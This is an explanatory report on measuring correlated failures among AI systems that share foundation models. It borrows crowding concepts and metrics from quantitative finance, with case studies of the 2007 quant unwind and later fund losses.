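# Measuring correlated failure across AI systems built on shared foundation models

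## What is a correlated failure, and why might AI systems share one?

Two or more AI systems have a correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than a stated baseline of independence predicts. Concern has grown because many commercial products run on a few large models, so a weakness in one model can appear in many products at once. Investors face a related problem called crowding, in which many of them hold similar positions and those who exit move prices against the rest.

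Suppose five firms each buy software from a different vendor to read and pay invoices. The products differ in name, price and appearance, but all five pass the text of each invoice to the same underlying model. A supplier to all five firms then changes the layout of its credit notes, which record money it owes to a customer. The amounts now appear in brackets instead of with a minus sign. The model processes the bracketed figure as a charge, so all five firms pay the supplier money that it owed to them.

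Each firm had tested its product beforehand and correctly found that it got one invoice in twenty wrong. All five products would fail on the same invoice about once in 3.2 million invoices if their failures were independent, but once in twenty if they always failed on the same invoices. No firm can tell from its own test which is the case. Even products with nothing in common will fail together somewhat more often than once in 3.2 million, because some invoices, such as smudged scans, are hard for any reader.

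The model underneath these products is a foundation model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for large machine-learning models that are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. Only well-resourced organisations can afford to build the most advanced ones, so there are few of them. Other companies adapt these models, sometimes only by giving them written instructions (a prompt) and sometimes by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples). A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of what the original learned, including its faults.

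The invoice products are also agents, meaning that they take actions as well as answer questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user of an agent sets the goal, while the agent chooses how to reach it, calls on tools or other AI systems, and acts directly, for instance by making a payment. It also describes a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's recorded weaknesses but not where customers will use it. Users know that, but may never learn of the weaknesses. Because nobody in the chain has all of this information, nobody is well placed to notice that five products share a flaw.

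*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among providers, while HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, supported only OpenAI models. The index counts products rather than how much they are used, and each model family contains many versions, so these figures show that shared failure is possible but not how extensive it would be.

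### Errors, decisions and losses

Errors, decisions and losses can each be correlated across AI systems, and people often confuse the three. An error is a departure from a right answer. A decision is what the system then does, and there may be no single right answer to compare it with. A loss is the harm that follows.

In the invoice case, all five products make the same error, so the errors are perfectly correlated, but the decisions can differ and the losses can be almost uncorrelated. Two of the vendors might hold every large payment until a person approves it. Of the three firms that do pay, two might recover the money by Friday, while the third runs short of cash and misses its payroll.

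Losses can also be correlated when nobody has made an error. For example, the five agents might each conclude, correctly, that the supplier is in financial trouble and stop paying in advance. Each decision is prudent on its own, but together they may bankrupt the supplier, and all five firms would then lose their deliveries. Crowding in finance is closer to this case than to the misread credit note.

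Correlated decisions may even be beneficial. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market rose, the price stayed closer on average to the asset's true value, because the models had accurate information and all pushed the price toward that value.

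In hiring, it is less clear who loses when employers' decisions coincide. Economists call a population of decision-makers that rely on the same or nearly the same model a monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can suit each employer separately and still leave society worse off when all of them adopt it. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg found that monoculture can help applicants find workable matches while making outcomes more variable for those at high risk. An applicant whom the shared model scores highly gets several offers and can choose among them, while one it scores poorly may get none.

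The distinction matters for measurement because each quantity requires different data. Correlating decisions requires only a record of what the systems did. Correlating errors also requires the correct answers, and correlating losses requires a measure of the harm in a common unit.

### Routes to a shared failure

The most direct cause of correlated failure is a shared base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. One of the two also handles images and probably derives from a text-only relative of the other. This agreement rate is related to the error correlation defined below, but the two are not interchangeable.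 The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* for October 2025 give the more practical example of firms that use the same models for help with coding and end up with very similar programs, and so with similar operational risks.

A shared base model also exposes the systems built on it to common shocks, single events that make many systems fail together. Staufer and colleagues mention service outages and safety regressions, where a new version behaves worse than the old one. A faulty update can reach every product built on the model on the same day, including products that had never made the same mistake before.

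Models from different developers can fail together because their training data and methods overlap. If a tax threshold changed last spring and most web pages still give the old figure, two models that learned from those pages will probably both repeat it. However, one developer may correct the error at a later stage of training, so *The Universe of Universes* (2026) goes too far in claiming that models with common training data necessarily fail together where the data is wrong or biased.

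Different models can make the same mistakes when writing code. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote programs and panels of models reviewed them over several rounds. The teams cut security flaws by up to half overall, but certain flaws became more common from round to round, and across different models. One was unsafe redirection, where a program forwards visitors to whatever address an attacker has put into a link. Review does little to catch a flaw when the reviewer has the same blind spot as the writer. Insecure public code in all the models' training data is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not establish why the models shared the flaw.

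Systems can also fail together because they receive the same information during use. In another simulation, Ross and colleagues gave every trading agent, in every round, eight comments falsely asserting that the displayed estimate of fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as they did with random traders alone. Each simulated market contained only one family of model, so its agents also shared a base model. But the same models had traded in the right direction every time when the comments were bland and mixed, so the false comments must have caused the mispricing.

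Financial authorities have warned about this route. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee again discussed agents that respond to similar information in its November assessment (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Neither warning describes an event that has already happened.

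It can be hard to tell from outside which of these routes led to a shared failure. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The agreement is higher than that between the two Llama relatives, which suggests a common base more than overlapping data, but this is a guess. The finding supports the caution in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a collection of models is.

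### How many independent systems are there?

A short calculation converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent systems. For N systems, let eᵢ be system i's error on a given case, measured from that system's average error. If every system's error has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have the same correlation ρ across cases (the error correlation), then the covariance of any two systems' errors is ρσ².

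The average error is ē = (e₁ + … + e_N)/N. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. There are N variances and N(N−1) ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the number of systems grows, because separate mistakes cancel. The term ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding more systems of the same kind cannot bring the total below it. If the correlation varies between pairs of systems, the formula still holds when ρ is the average correlation.

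Independent systems would have no floor. The average of M independent systems has variance σ²/M, so one can ask which M gives the same variance as the N correlated systems. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives the effective number:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, ten systems have an effective number of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.4) = 10/4.6, or about 2.2. As N grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

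| Systems | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.17 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The same algebra applies when outcomes are recorded only as success or failure. In that case, e is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, minus the average. Two invoice products that each fail 5% of the time would both fail on 0.25% of invoices if their failures were independent. With ρ = 0.4, they both fail on 2.15%, more than eight times as often. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more systems, pairwise correlation does not determine how often all of them fail at once.

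*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the effective number to a working system. Five language models judged whether software packages were related to cryptography, and a majority vote decided each case. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was about three times what five independent voters would have produced, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.52 and an effective number of about 1.6. However, this correlation is between the models' answers, not their errors. Five excellent models would all say yes to a real cryptography package and no to a spreadsheet, and the same calculation would count their agreement as redundancy.

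Ross and colleagues split the part of an agent's behaviour that does not correct mispricing into three components: one shared by its model family, one shared by every agent in the same environment, and noise specific to the agent. The two shared components produce the correlation ρ. Suppose the three components account for 30%, 10% and 60% of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and two agents from different families have a correlation of 0.1. The split assumes that the family components are independent. Overlapping training data across developers breaks that assumption, and its effect would appear in the environment component, where an analyst could mistake it for the effect of common news.

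All of this mathematics comes from older work in statistics and finance. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take the effective number from the design effect, a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble each other. Chen credits the variance floor to classical portfolio theory, which studies how to spread money across assets. In that theory, N is the number of assets held in equal amounts, σ² is the variance of each asset's return and ρ is the correlation between returns. The shrinking term is the risk specific to individual companies, such as a factory fire, which an investor can dilute by holding more companies. The floor is the risk that affects all of them, such as a recession. The formulas match because a portfolio's return and a population's average error are both averages of correlated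 quantities.

Correlated investment returns and correlated AI errors share the same algebra but little else. Investors get a steady stream of returns in a common unit from prices, whereas measuring error correlation requires testing every system on the same cases and knowing the right answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identified the lack of established methods for modelling the effects of single points of failure in AI as a key evidence gap. Investors have worked on their version of the problem for longer, particularly since August 2007, when funds that looked independent lost money together on the same trades. Can the tools they built to measure shared positions also measure shared errors and decisions among AI systems, or shared alignment failures, in which systems act against what their developers or users intend?

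## What happened when quantitative funds crowded into the same trades?

Most of the funds that lost money together in August 2007 were long/short equity funds. A long/short fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short others it expects to do badly, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the two sides are the same size, a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on the fund, and it is called market-neutral. Quantitative funds, or quants, use computer models to choose the shares, often hundreds at a time.

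Profits on such a portfolio are thin, so managers enlarge them with leverage, taking positions larger than the investors' own money. A fund with $25 million of capital might buy $100 million of shares and short another $100 million. Its leverage is 8:1 counting both sides, and a profit of $2 million gives a return of 8%. Leverage enlarges losses in the same proportion. After a loss, the lender may make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund that cannot meet it has to sell.

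### August 2007

The trouble in markets in the summer of 2007 came from American mortgages, while quantitative funds mainly held shares. Yet the funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, days when the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost 5% to 30% that month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve that simple risk models assume, even one such day would be too rare to expect in the lifetime of the universe, so the models must have badly understated the risk.

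Funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day this "contrarian" strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The weight on share i is

ωᵢ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is yesterday's return on share i and R_m is yesterday's average return. The weights add up to zero, which makes the strategy market-neutral. It profits when yesterday's price moves reverse and loses when they continue. A large fund that sells off its portfolio over several days pushes the same prices the same way each day, so an unusual loss on the strategy can reveal a sell-off that nobody has announced.

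| Leverage | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% | −0.43% |
| 8:1 | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% | −1.72% |

At 2:1 leverage, the strategy lost a total of 6.85% over the three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. To choose a realistic leverage, Khandani and Lo looked at how the strategy's profits had shrunk as more money competed for them. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 and 0.13% in 2007. To keep earning its 1998 return, a fund needed leverage of nearly 8:1 in 2006 and 9:1 in 2007. At 8:1, the simulated fund lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days, within the 5% to 30% range that real funds reported. Because the leverage figure came from earlier returns and not from the August losses, this match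 is some evidence that the simulation is realistic, though a range that wide is easy to match.

Most of the loss reversed on Friday 10 August. A fund that had kept every position would have ended the week down 1.72%. Compounding the same daily returns at a constant leverage of 8:1, which requires selling as capital shrinks, gives a loss of about 5.5%. Many managers cut their positions much further than constant leverage required on Wednesday and Thursday, and missed more of the recovery.

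Khandani and Lo took the rebound as evidence that someone had sold in a hurry, because prices moved by bad news about the companies would probably not have come back within days. Their results by company size also support this explanation. The worst three-day loss, 9.33%, was among mid-sized companies, where market-neutral quants were most likely to trade. This was because the largest companies offered the strategy little profit and the shares of the smallest were hard to trade in bulk.

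### The hours of the sell-off

A year later the same two economists analyzed about 805 million individual trades from July to September 2007 in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008). They simulated five portfolios, each of which ranked shares by one well-known measure, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. One measure was book-to-market, a company's accounting value relative to its share price, and another was price momentum, a share's return over most of the past year.

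If real funds were closing portfolios like these, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded more than those in the middle, and in early August they did. The five rankings together explained more than 10% of the variation in how much different shares traded, having never explained more than 5% before July.

To find when the selling started, Khandani and Lo ran the contrarian strategy every five minutes instead of every day. At that speed it resembles market-making, which is buying when others want to sell and selling when others want to buy, for a small profit each time. They inferred two unwinds, or rapid closings of positions. The first began at about 10:45 a.m. on 1 August and ended by 11:30. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m., with the largest losses in financial companies' shares. That Monday was the first day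 in their sample on which the five-minute strategy lost money across all shares. The daily strategy trades on the previous day's moves, so its results could not show the same sell-off until Tuesday.

On Wednesday 8 August, the five-minute strategy's average loss jumped to 0.19% per five-minute holding period, from about 0.01% on Monday and Tuesday. Trading in the ranked shares was heavy all week, so the unwinds alone do not explain why Wednesday and Thursday were so much worse. Khandani and Lo suspect that market-makers had pulled back. Official market-makers on the exchanges had a duty to keep trading, but hedge funds had taken over much of the market-making and could stop at any time.

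Their other evidence for a withdrawal is weaker. They estimated how far a trade of a given size moved the price, and found that this price impact rose again on Friday the 10th. But that was two days after the supposed withdrawal, when prices were already recovering. The same estimates show that trading had become more expensive well before August. Between 2 July and 26 July, the estimated impact of any given trade rose by half. Because the model uses the logarithm of the trade's size, this meant that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a price as much as one of about $353,000 had on 2 July, a comparison that makes the change sound more dramatic than it was.

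Contrarian positions opened on 8 or 9 August and held for five days earned more than 8% at 2:1 leverage, which rewarded investors who could still buy. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five simulated portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th. Khandani and Lo suggest that the portfolios recovered because investors brought in new money to buy the bargains, because the forced sellers had finished, or both.

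Both studies use real prices and trades but simulated portfolios, and they infer the sell-offs, their timing and the market-makers' withdrawal from how those portfolios behaved. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". They do not know who sold first. In 2007 they thought it was most likely a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies, which had lost money on credit and sold shares to raise cash. In 2008 they added the possibility that several quants had each decided to reduce leverage as a precaution, without knowing how many others held the same shares. In the first paper they said that insiders already knew what had happened, but in the second they allowed that even those directly involved may not have seen the whole picture.

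### How forced selling spreads

Whoever sold first, Khandani and Lo describe a sequence that does not depend on the seller's identity.

1. Many funds hold similar positions. The quants had searched the same historical data for patterns, so they tended to find the same ones, and many of them managed risk with software from the same few vendors.
2. One fund has to raise cash or cut its borrowing, perhaps because of losses somewhere else entirely. It sells what it can sell fastest, which in 2007 meant shares.
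3. Its haste moves prices. The shares it owned fall as it sells them, and the shares it had shorted rise as it buys them back.
4. Funds with similar positions lose on both sides, even though nothing has changed at the companies.
5. Those funds now have to sell too. One with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions that loses $25 million finds its leverage at 10.7:1. To get back to 8:1 it must close $200 million of positions, or eight dollars for every dollar lost. Its trades move prices again, and the losses spread further.

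Funds in a crowded trade can lose money together even if their positions are not mistakes. Khandani and Lo imagine a group of funds that buy every share with an odd-numbered identification code and short every share with an even-numbered one. The strategy is absurd, but if enough money followed it and one large fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money, and so would funds with quite different methods that happened to own some of the same shares.

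### Long-Term Capital Management and March 2020

The same sequence had occurred in the bond market in August 1998. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, and several rivals held positions that lost money if risky bonds became cheaper relative to safe ones. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its government bonds, and investors everywhere moved into safer ones. Lenders made margin calls, so the funds sold bonds that few people wanted to buy, which lowered prices and led to more margin calls. LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August alone, and a consortium bailed it out in September.

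Khandani and Lo also ran their contrarian strategy through those two months, and it showed no sign of stress. They suggest three possible reasons why the bond losses did not spread to long/short equity funds the way the mortgage losses did nine years later: fewer firms ran both kinds of strategy, long/short funds held less money, and they probably used less leverage. LTCM and its rivals held trades as crowded as those of the quant funds in 2007, but few of them also held shares they could sell to cover their losses.

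In March 2020 the crowded trade was in US Treasury bonds. Many hedge funds had bought the bonds and sold futures on them to earn a small difference in price, mostly with money borrowed for very short periods. As the pandemic spread, investors of all kinds sold Treasuries for cash. The price difference moved against the funds, and clearing houses demanded more collateral on the futures. The funds sold bonds to dealers who already had more than they could easily hold, until the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale. Foreign investors and mutual funds also sold heavily, and economists disagree about how much the hedge funds added to the disorder.

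### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Quants lost money together again in the summer of 2025, but slowly. Goldman Sachs estimated that they lost 4.2% between June and late July, while US share prices rose by about 8%. Stock-pickers who rely on human judgement did not have similar losses. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) attributes much of the damage to bets against the same kinds of company. Heavily shorted shares rose, especially those that were also volatile or belonged to unprofitable companies, and they rose by more than the separate effects of those traits would predict.

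Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), citing Goldman, reports that funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades, particularly short positions. To close a short position, a fund has to buy the shares, which raises the price for everyone still short. The trigger is unclear. MSCI found signs that investors were leaving crowded positions, but it had no data on what the funds held, and it sells tools for measuring crowding. It calls its explanation plausible, which seems fair.

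In October the losses came from momentum trades, which follow recent winners. According to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*, profitable positions in technology shares, gold and cryptocurrency reversed abruptly. A $20 billion fund run by Renaissance Technologies reportedly lost about 15% by the 10th of the month, although quant funds as a group were down only 1.7%.

Most of the 2026 losses involved shares in AI companies and their suppliers. These episodes concern what the funds had bought, and nothing in the reports suggests that funds lost money because they shared an AI model. Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that quant funds' return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July. The funds had bet against crowded parts of the market while chipmakers' shares were swinging sharply, and heavy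 borrowing by small investors in South Korea made the swings larger. In Goldman Sachs' *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks?* on 22 July, the bank's Vincent Lin described the record selling of technology shares as a "healthy reset".

The October sell-off was harder to call healthy. Investors had begun to doubt that AI companies could keep borrowing at the pace their spending required. By 10:30 a.m. on 15 October, shares that many hedge funds owned had fallen by 1.8 standard deviations and shares that many had shorted had risen by 1.2, according to Goldman figures in 许 (2026), *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”*. When both happen at once, funds are probably closing positions on both sides to reduce their borrowing, rather than simply turning against AI. Quantitative funds were the only type to make money the day before, but on the 15th they had their worst day since August.

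Other kinds of fund fell with them. By Goldman's count, stock-pickers, quants and multi-strategy funds each lost more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026, which had not happened between the pandemic and the end of 2025 (*Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week*, 2026). The third day was 15 October, but 许 puts the stock-pickers' loss at that day's close at only 0.5%, so they may have been down more than 0.8% only until a late rally. Over the whole month, an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87% (Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*). Funds responded by cutting their leverage faster than at any time since March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*.

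Hedge funds later lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*). The evidence for all of these recent episodes is weaker than for 2007, because many of the figures come from Goldman's records of its own clients and because it is easy to call a trade crowded after everyone in it has lost money.

### Separating similarity from leverage and illiquidity

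In 1998, 2007 and 2020, funds had used borrowed money to take similar positions, buyers were scarce, and the trigger came from outside the crowded trade. October 2026 looks much the same. Summer 2025 differs because nobody has identified a forced seller or an outside shock, and the losses were correspondingly gradual.

A simplified calculation shows how much each factor matters. Suppose a group of similar funds has $6.25 billion of capital and leverage of 8:1, so its positions come to $50 billion. Another fund with the same positions has to sell $2 billion of them. If every $10 billion of selling moves prices by 1%, the sale moves them by 0.2%, which costs the group $100 million. To restore its leverage, the group sells $800 million, which moves prices by another 0.08%. Each round of selling is 40% as large as the one before. Together, the rounds move prices by 0.33%, and the group loses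 2.7% of its capital.

In general, the size of each round relative to the one before is

k = L²C / D

where L is leverage, C is the capital of the funds with similar positions, and D is the amount of selling that would move prices by 100% if impact kept growing in proportion. The total price move is the first move divided by (1 − k). If k reaches 1, the selling does not die out until new buyers arrive. Leverage enters twice, because it makes the positions larger and also makes funds sell more for each dollar they lose.

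| Leverage | Loss of capital if $10 billion of selling moves prices by 1% | Loss of capital if $5 billion does |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 8:1 | 2.7% | 16% |

The calculation doesn't account for positions shrinking as funds sell, so it somewhat overstates the later rounds. But it shows why a withdrawal of market-makers on 8 August could have done so much harm. Halving the market's capacity to absorb sales makes the loss six times as large at 8:1, compared with slightly more than twice as large at 4:1.

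Similarity enters the formula only through C, which is zero if no other fund holds the same positions. In that case, the price move stops at the first 0.2%. But similarity does not start the selling. The simulated contrarian strategy made money on average in every year from 1995 to 2007, before costs, and funds that traded in similar ways could have kept profiting together as long as none had to exit quickly.

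Losses spread from one fund to the next through prices, and many groups of AI systems have no comparable link. When one of the five invoice products overpays a supplier, the other four don't become more likely to overpay. But AI agents that trade in the same market can share a model and also move the prices that the others depend on.

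## How do investors measure crowding?

To use the formula k = L²C/D, an investor would need to know how much capital other funds have in similar positions (C), how much leverage they use (L) and how much selling the market can absorb (D). None of these figures is public. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, note that researchers don't know exactly which investors follow a given strategy and cannot observe how much those investors borrow or sell short. Investors therefore estimate crowding from regulatory filings and prices.

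Investors on one side of a crowded trade bought on the same signal and will probably sell on the same signal, whereas the people who sold to them may have had various reasons. Comparing the amount of buying with the amount of selling would not reveal this, because every purchase is also a sale. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) calls crowding "somewhat paradoxical" for this reason.

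The usual measures address three questions: who holds the same positions, how quickly the holders could get out, and which prices move together.

### Overlap in holdings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires institutions that manage more than $100 million to list their larger shareholdings at the end of each quarter on Form 13F. *Crowded Spaces and Anomalies* (Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta, 2023) reports that the database of these filings covered about 400 institutions in 1980 and more than 4,000 in 2020.

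To compare two funds, write each portfolio as a list of weights w, the fractions of its money in each share. The cosine similarity of funds A and B is

s = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The numerator multiplies the two funds' weights share by share and adds the results. Each |w| is the square root of the sum of that fund's squared weights. If neither fund has short positions, s runs from 0 (no shares in common) to 1 (identical proportions).

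| | Share P | Share Q | Share R | Share S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Fund B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

For these two funds, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The square roots are √0.38 = 0.616 and √0.36 = 0.6, so the similarity is 0.24 / (0.616 × 0.6), or 0.65.

A simpler alternative, the Jaccard index, divides the number of stocks that both funds own by the number that either owns. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if Fund B cut P and R to 2% each and put the other 96% into S, but the cosine similarity would fall to 0.02. *The Network of U.S. Mutual Fund Investments* (2018) tracked both kinds of overlap through the global financial crisis. The average overlap between two funds fell by 13% on the Jaccard index and by 17% on a measure that uses the weights.

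For a group of M portfolios, Chincarini and colleagues average the similarity over all pairs:

average similarity = (Σ sᵢⱼ − M) / (M² − M)

The sum includes each portfolio's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so they subtract M. Correlation is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's average from its values.

Form 13F leaves out short positions, which make up about half of a market-neutral fund. Institutions also have 45 days after the end of a quarter to file it. The worst of the August 2007 sell-off was over by the 10th, but funds had until the 14th to report their positions as of 30 June. A manager who looked up a rival that week might have found no positions more recent than the end of March.

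The formula also uses only proportions, so a $10 million fund counts as much as a $10 billion one. Two funds that both copy the S&P 500 have a similarity of 1, although neither is pursuing a strategy that could become crowded in the usual sense. *Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) deals with this by using active weights, which measure how much more or less of a share a fund owns than the company's size would suggest. It then links funds to shares in a network, where a share scores highly if many funds are overweight in it, especially funds that are also overweight in other high-scoring shares. To get the final score, it subtracts the same calculation for underweight positions.

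### Time to exit

Portfolios with little overlap can still be crowded into a single company. Suppose 100 funds each hold equal amounts of 50 stocks, and the only stock any two of them share is that of one small company. The similarity between any two funds is 1/50, or 0.02. But if each fund has $20 million in that company, together they own a $2 billion stake that may be very hard to sell.

Chincarini and colleagues measure this difficulty with a ratio called days-ADV, short for days of average daily volume:

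days-ADV = value of the crowd's holding / average value traded per day

Investors compare crowding to a crowded room, where the time needed to leave depends on the number of people and the size of the door. If $20 million of the small company's shares change hands on a normal day, the 100 funds would need 100 days to sell their shares, even if nobody else were selling. If the funds could make up only a fifth of each day's trading without driving the price down, they would need 500 days.

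Days-ADV has moved quite differently from overlap. In filings from 1980 to 2021, Chincarini and colleagues found that days-ADV fell steeply in the first half of the period, mainly because trading volume soared in the late 1990s, and has risen since the end of the 2000s. Overlap, measured by average cosine similarity, fell from 2000 to 2009, rose sharply in the following years and began to fall again around 2018.

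A measure of crowding depends on which investors it counts. Chincarini and colleagues count all institutions, which owned almost 79% of a typical company's shares around 2019. These include pension funds and index funds, which rarely need to sell in a hurry. SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights* (2024) describes a commercial measure that counts only hedge funds' holdings, relative to both daily trading volume and the number of shares available to trade.

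The ratio's bigger weakness is that it divides by trading volume on ordinary days. In August 2007, market-makers appear to have withdrawn just when the funds needed them, so exiting would have taken longer than the ratio implied.

Of the measures here, days-ADV is the closest to the multiplier k. It divides the value of the crowd's positions, L × C, by trading volume, which is a rough guide to D. The ratio therefore approximates LC/D, which lacks the second L in k. If two crowds own the same shares in the same amounts, but one has leverage of 8:1 and the other 2:1, they have the same days-ADV, but the first crowd's k is four times as large.

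### Comomentum

Lou and Polk look for the effect of crowding on prices instead of using filings. If many investors buy the same shares at about the same time, they push the prices up together, so the shares' returns should be more closely correlated than similarities between the companies' businesses would explain.

Momentum investors, who buy recent winners and short recent losers, have particular trouble telling how crowded their trade is, because each purchase raises the share's price and makes it look more attractive to the next momentum investor. Investors who buy cheap shares can at least see them become less cheap as others buy.

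The calculation has five steps:

1. At the end of each month, rank all shares by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month. The top tenth are the winners and the bottom tenth are the losers.
2. Take each share's 52 weekly returns over the past year and subtract the average return of its industry.
3. Remove the part of each return that three standard factors explain. These are the return on the whole market, the difference between small and large companies, and the difference between companies with high and low book-to-market ratios.
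4. Correlate what remains of each share's return with what remains of the average return on the other shares in its group.
5. Average these correlations within the winners and within the losers, and take the mean of the two averages.

In symbols,

comomentum = ½ (ρ_W + ρ_L), with ρ_W = (1/N_W) Σ Corr(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ | market, size, value)

where rᵢ is the industry-adjusted return on winner i, r₋ᵢ is the average for the other winners, and N_W is the number of winners. The definition of ρ_L is the same for the losers. Lou and Polk treat the two groups separately because some momentum investors, such as many mutual funds, cannot sell short and so trade only the winners.

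Step 3 matters because most shares move together whether or not investors have crowded into them. Suppose the variance of a share's weekly return is 100, of which 50 comes from the market, 45 from news about the company and 5 from momentum investors' trades. Two such shares have a raw correlation of 55/100 = 0.55, nearly all of it due to the market. Without the market's part, the correlation is 5/50 = 0.10, all of it due to the momentum investors. If the market becomes more volatile and its part doubles to 100, the raw correlation rises to 105/150 = 0.70, but the correlation without the market's part stays at 0.10 because crowding hasn't changed.

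The industry adjustment works the same way for news that affects a single industry. After a year of rising oil prices, the winners include many oil companies, and their shares move together no matter who owns them.

Subtracting a factor can erase some of the evidence of crowding. If funds crowd into small companies, for example, their trades move the size factor itself. Lou and Polk repeated their analysis without the factor controls and report that their main results held.

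Adjusting returns for shared news can also remove too little. Comomentum rose in the 2008 financial crisis, and Lou and Polk attribute this to investors selling bank shares that had already fallen, a kind of momentum trading. But banks also shared a lot of bad news that year, and an industry average and three factors may not have captured all of it. Better evidence that comomentum reflects trading comes from following the same shares over time. Their correlation peaks in the year they are ranked and decays over the next three, whereas correlation caused by a lasting resemblance between the companies would not fade like that.

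From 1965 to 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. These numbers cannot serve as ρ in the effective-number formula, because each is a correlation between one share and the average of a large group, in which most company-specific movement cancels out. If every pair of shares has correlation ρ, one share's correlation with a large group's average is about √ρ. A comomentum of 0.092 therefore implies a pairwise correlation of only about 0.01.

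Comomentum doesn't identify the investors or show how much they own. It also depends on their trading during the year, so it may barely detect a crowd that bought two years ago and hasn't traded since.

Volpati and colleagues, several of whom work at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, measured crowding using trades instead of returns. They calculated the trades a momentum investor would need to make each day and correlated them with the balance of buying and selling in about 1,600 US shares from 2011 to 2018. The correlation was only a little over 1% in size, but it was statistically significant and grew from 2012 onwards.

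The correlation between momentum investors' expected trades and the trades in the market data was at first negative. When these investors should have been buying, the data showed more trades that looked like sales. Volpati and colleagues think this happened because momentum funds mostly post offers and wait, while the market data classify each trade as a purchase or a sale based on the party who accepts the offer. Their explanation is convincing because the correlation was positive in a separate set of institutional orders that recorded whether each client was buying or selling.

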